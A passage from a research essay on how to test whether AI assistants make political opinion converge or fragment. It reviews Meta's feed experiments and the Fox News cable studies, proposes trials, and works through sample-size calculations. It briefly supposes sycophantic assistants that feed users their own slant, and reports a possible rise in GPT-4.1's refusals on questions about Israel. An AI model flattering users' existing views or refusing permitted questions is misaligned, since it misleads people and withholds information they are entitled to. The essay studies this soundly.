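Three larger experiments, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 presidential election, had found no effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the samples were about 23,000 and 21,000 people, and those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms but did not become detectably more or less polarized. A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Opinions did not change, but people knew less about the news, because more of the reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

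The third experiment tested the "echo chamber" directly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, those sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable change in eight kinds of attitude, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, the size of the shift on X.

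The change in what people read was smaller than it sounds, because only about 7% of what a typical user saw on Facebook concerned politics. Sources from the other side rose from 21% to 28% of the feed, and politically mixed sources filled most of the remaining space. People also reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Meta's experiments only took things away. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and any effect on their opinions or their choice of friends and groups might already have happened. Nyhan and colleagues accept that adding like-minded material could polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. But they found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. If years of use had fixed people's opinions, newer members should have responded more. X also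 has more political content than Meta's platforms and a different owner, so the contrast between switching on and switching off is a plausible but not established explanation for Meta's results.

### How Fox News spread across the cable map

Experiments on social media last weeks or months, but Fox News had years to influence its viewers. After it launched in October 1996, local cable companies with little room for new channels added it at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, whose predecessor had made an early deal with Fox, carried it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which made a deal later, carried it in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns could therefore differ in access for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

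DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox than in towns that had not. They found no such difference in earlier elections, which suggests that the towns that gained Fox were not already turning Republican. Turnout rose too, especially in Democratic districts, so some of the gain came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home.

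Their data had a serious flaw. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places counted as having no access to Fox in 2000 did have it. With better records, the estimated Republican gain fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random errors would have made the original estimate too low, so the errors probably followed some pattern. Researchers will find it even harder to establish who has access to an assistant that anyone can open in a browser.

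Within a few years almost every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where Fox had different channel numbers. People watch channels with low numbers more, and Fox's number in a town depended largely on which slots were free when it arrived. A typical difference in channel number led to 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week and raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people whose viewing it changed. Fox's channel number did not predict how an area had voted before Fox existed or how much Fox local satellite subscribers watched. The satellite result makes sense because satellite companies used one national list of channels.

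Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people prefer channels close to their own views, and their views move toward the channels they watch. In it, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008, after its audience had grown and its coverage had become more conservative. The 2008 figure relies heavily on the model's assumptions, but it shows how an effect that looks minor soon after a channel's launch could become important.

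The same model can produce either convergence or fragmentation. In the working-paper version, Martin and Yurukoglu (2014) simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years. The distribution of opinion gradually split into two peaks, and a standard index of polarization rose by about 2.5%. When they removed people's preference for like-minded news, the distribution kept a single peak, fewer people held extreme views, and average opinion moved to the right. Assistants could resemble the second simulation, because few people seem to choose one for its politics. But if sycophantic assistants give each user the slant they would have chosen anyway, the first simulation is the better guide.

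### Switching memory on for six months

A trial of an assistant's memory feature could borrow the design of the X experiment. Researchers would switch memory on for a random half of people who had never used it, and off for a random half of long-time users. At the start, after three months and after six, everyone would answer questions about their policy views, how certain they are of them and their feelings toward the parties. A browser extension like the one in the Princeton audit could record the assistant's answers, so that researchers could check whether memory changed them.

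If Democrats and Republicans whose assistants had memory ended up further apart than those whose assistants did not, that would be evidence that personalization fragments opinion. A smaller gap with memory would be evidence of convergence, though it is hard to see why memory would narrow the gap. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because both groups would be using an assistant, which could be drawing all of them together without the trial detecting it.

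The main difficulty is that memory also makes an assistant more useful. People whose assistant has memory may ask it more questions, and their opinions could change because of the extra use rather than because the answers suit them better. It could help to add a third group whose assistant remembers practical details, such as a person's job and preferred writing style, but nothing that hints at their politics.

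*AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, a related trial registered by researchers at University College London, is planned to run from August 2026 to September 2027. Participants will first discuss their political views with an AI interviewer and then use AI to help them estimate the probability of future events. The trial will test whether people mistake AI's repetition of their own opinion for independent support. Predictions make a good test because they can be checked against what happens, but a person can change their forecast of an election without changing their view of the candidates.

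Researchers can keep people in a trial for more than one session. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a ChatGPT-like assistant. The researchers randomly varied the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, and neither made an overall difference to psychological and social outcomes. People who chose to use the assistant more had worse outcomes, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. A political trial would face the same problem if it compared heavy users with light users instead of comparing its randomly assigned groups.

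### Helping non-users to start

To study what happens when someone starts using an assistant, researchers could recruit people who do not yet use one and offer a random half of them a free subscription, some training and a payment for regular use. To preserve the random assignment, they would compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who received no offer.

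This comparison is the most direct test of whether assistants make opinions more alike. A narrower spread of opinion in the group that received the offer, or a smaller gap between its Democrats and Republicans, would support convergence, while a wider spread or gap would support fragmentation. Researchers should also test whether people on each side still know the same facts, since Meta's experiment on reshares changed knowledge but not attitudes.

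Low take-up is the greatest threat to such a study. Many people will ignore the offer, and some in the comparison group will start using an assistant on their own. The result will also apply only to people who start because of the offer, and these late adopters may react differently from the enthusiasts who began in 2023.

The closest match among trials now listed is in Latin America. Cao (2024) registered a plan, *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, to randomly assign 12,000 people to 20 groups, give them different AI tools and news reports, and track their political attitudes for several weeks. According to the registry's record of changes, the end date has moved from May 2025 to the end of December 2026. If the groups are equal in size, each has 600 people, and a comparison of two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. That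 is larger than the shift on X, so the team may have to combine groups to find smaller effects.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a longer study. For six months, one group would use an assistant freely, another would use the same model with an instruction to present several perspectives, and a third would have no assistant. The second group is useful because if free use made people more extreme and balanced use did not, the cause would probably be how the assistant answers rather than how much time people spend on politics. But with only 600 to 900 people in total, the study could detect only a large effect.

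Researchers could instead pay existing users to stop. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* cites a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization, so taking a medium away can have an effect. Quitting can also reduce political knowledge, as the title of *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* indicates. Paying people to quit is easier to organise than finding non-users, but given the results on X, researchers who found that quitting had no effect could conclude little about the effect of starting.

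### Releases, outages and bans

Companies and governments sometimes create comparisons by accident, as the cable companies did with Fox. An assistant or a new feature may reach one country, language or type of phone months before another. Researchers could use surveys or election results to compare how opinion changes in places that receive it early and places that receive it late. If the gap between parties narrowed after each release, that would be good evidence of convergence, while a gap that widened each time would suggest fragmentation.

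A release that reaches everyone at once is much less useful because, as in the Reddit study by Wang and colleagues, it leaves no group without access to compare against. With staggered releases, researchers can also repeat DellaVigna and Kaplan's check on earlier elections. If opinion in the early places was changing before the assistant arrived, something else was responsible for that change.

The timing of a release is rarely random, however. A company may start with rich, English-speaking countries or delay a feature where regulation is strict, and politics in those places may be changing for other reasons. Phone settings might offer a better comparison, much like Fox's channel number. If two phones are otherwise similar but only one opens an assistant at the press of a button, its owners will probably use the assistant more.

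Bans and outages take an assistant away, so they have the same weakness as Meta's experiments. Italy's data-protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, but determined users could get around the block, and far fewer people relied on assistants than do now. An outage of a few hours is too short to change anyone's politics, but it could show what people use instead. If they turn to a search engine, assistants may make little difference to what they believe, since trials have found that people learn about as much from either. The difference could be larger if they turn to social media.

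### Opinion panels, chat logs and a record of the answers

A modern version of Lazarsfeld's monthly panel would need three kinds of data. Participants would answer opinion surveys every month and donate their conversations with assistants. Researchers would also ask the main models the same political questions every week and save the answers.

The weekly record can reveal a sudden change in an assistant's answers that its users did not cause. Suppose one company's assistant starts giving more favourable answers about a carbon tax in March, while its rivals' answers stay the same. Researchers could compare how the opinions of each company's users change between February and April. If only the first company's users come to favour the tax more, the new answers are a likely cause. As a check, researchers could test whether opinions held steady on subjects where the answers stayed the same.

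To distinguish convergence from fragmentation, researchers would compare the answers Democrats and Republicans receive before and after a model update. If the answers became more similar and the two groups' opinions then moved closer together, that would favour convergence, while less similar answers followed by diverging opinions would favour fragmentation. Researchers can't tell from chat logs alone whether the answers changed people's opinions, because someone who is already becoming more conservative will ask more conservative questions.

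The main weakness of studies that use donated conversations is that they depend on volunteers. Volunteers are probably more trusting and less worried about privacy than other users, and may delete their most revealing chats before donating. They may also ask different questions once they know that someone will read them. Researchers could compare volunteers' survey answers with those of panel members who refuse to donate, but would still not know what those who refused had asked the AI.

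AI Watchman, Metaxa and Engler's weekly recording project, covers hundreds of topics. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, it detected a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to answer questions about Israel. In another project, which ran for four months, answers about the 2024 presidential election changed shortly before the vote. A researcher who tested the models only once would have missed both.

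Regularly recording models' answers is expensive because the answers vary by chance, so each question has to be repeated. Metaxa and Engler recommend putting each question to a model 15 to 25 times. A weekly round of 300 questions, put to five models 20 times each, would produce 30,000 answers, or about 1.6 million a year. Asking the questions as two invented users, one supporting each party, would double the total. The recorded answers may also differ from what people see in the companies' apps, and a model small enough to run on a phone may answer differently from one in a data centre. Metaxa and Engler expect some companies to resist, as social media companies have, and want legal protection for researchers who test or monitor models.

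### How many people would a trial need?

The usual target is 80% power, which means that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a comparison of average opinion in two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The two numbers in brackets come from the significance threshold and the 80% target. *R*² is the share of the variation in people's final answers that their earlier answers explain.

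A reasonable target for *d* is 0.05, less than half the shift on X. If opinion follows a bell curve centred on the line between two sides, a shift of that size moves about 2% of people across the line, enough to decide many elections. Without earlier answers (*R*² = 0), detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group. If earlier answers explain 70% of the variation, 1,900 are enough. The formula also fits the Meta research. For two groups of about 11,700 and an *R*² of 0.7, it gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.02, and Nyhan and colleagues report 0.019 for affective polarization.

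Convergence is harder to detect than a shift in the average. If the gap between two parties narrows by 0.05 standard deviations, each party may have moved by only half that amount, and halving an effect quadruples the sample. For the overall spread of opinion, researchers can compare the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the two groups. If answers follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the formula is

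*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the variance in one group divided by the variance in the other, and ln is the natural logarithm. A 5% fall in variance makes *r* 0.95 and requires about 12,000 people per group. That is a small change. It would happen if everyone moved 2.5% of the way toward the average, which would narrow a gap of 40 points to 39. Earlier answers help less here, multiplying the sample by 1 − *R*⁴, or 0.51 when *R*² is 0.7.

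A study that only encourages people to use an assistant needs a much larger sample still. If the offer increases the share of people using one by only 20 percentage points, it doesn't change whether the other four-fifths of the group use one. An effect of 0.05 among those who start then averages 0.01 across the whole group. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 / *u*², where *u* is the increase in the share using an assistant, so an increase of 0.2 requires a sample 25 times as large.

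| What the study needs to detect | People per group | If earlier answers explain 70% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,300 | 1,900 |
| Gap between two equal-sized parties changes by 0.05 standard deviations | 25,000 | 7,500 |
| Variance falls by 5% | 12,000 | 6,100 |
| Average shifts by 0.05 among new users, when an offer raises use by 20 points | 157,000 | 47,000 |

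These sample sizes are minimums. About 18% of the people who entered the X experiment dropped out before the final survey, so a team that needs 6,300 people would need to recruit about 7,700. Careless survey answers also make convergence harder to detect, because they add random variation that doesn't shrink as opinions converge. If that variation makes up 30% of the variance in answers, a 5% fall in the variance of real opinions shows up as a 3.5% fall, which takes about 25,000 people per group to detect. Comparing towns or countries takes even more people, because neighbours tend to change their minds together.

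Money is therefore usually better spent on getting participants to use the assistant than on recruiting more participants. If a larger payment raised use by 60 percentage points instead of 20, the sample-size multiplier would fall from 25 to about 3, and a trial with good earlier data could detect the average shift with about 5,200 people per group.

A memory trial would be cheaper, since its participants already want to use an assistant, but detecting a change in the gap between parties could still require 15,000 people, whom an AI company could easily find. Meta's agreement with its academic partners is a possible model, because the company could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not block the results. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, which kept them independent, but they had a smaller sample and relied on most participants' own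 reports that they had kept to the assigned feed.

### Friends, newsrooms and new models

Even a large trial would miss some effects, because it compares people who have an assistant with people who don't, and assistants may influence both. In 2010, researchers randomly assigned which of 61 million Facebook users would see messages encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends, almost all of them close friends. Opinions may spread less easily than a reminder to vote, but a trial that didn't account for this spread could be badly wrong. If an assistant moved its users by 5 points and their friends in the comparison group by 2, the trial would measure an effect of only 3 points.

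Researchers can measure such effects by randomising places as well as people. They might offer an assistant to a tenth of the adults in some towns and to half in others. If people who received no offer changed their opinions more in the second group of towns, they were probably picking up views from the people around them. Such a study needs many towns, however many people live in each.

Effects on journalists and politicians are even harder to isolate. If reporters everywhere use the same few models for background research, people who never open a chatbot will read articles that those models influenced. Parties may rewrite their websites to suit assistants, and news organisations may cut staff if readers stop visiting their pages. These changes affect both groups in a trial, so comparing the groups does not measure them. The Fox studies had the same limitation. If Republican candidates across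 the country changed their message because of Fox, comparing towns with and without the channel would not show the effect of that change.

The assistant may also change before the trial ends. A company might replace its model twice during a six-month study. If the first version moved users' opinions closer together and the next moved them further apart, the final survey could show no effect. Researchers could ask the company to keep one version for the whole study, but by the end they would be testing a product that most people had stopped using. They would do better to let the model change, record its answers every week and recruit participants in several waves, so that they can compare people who started with different versions.
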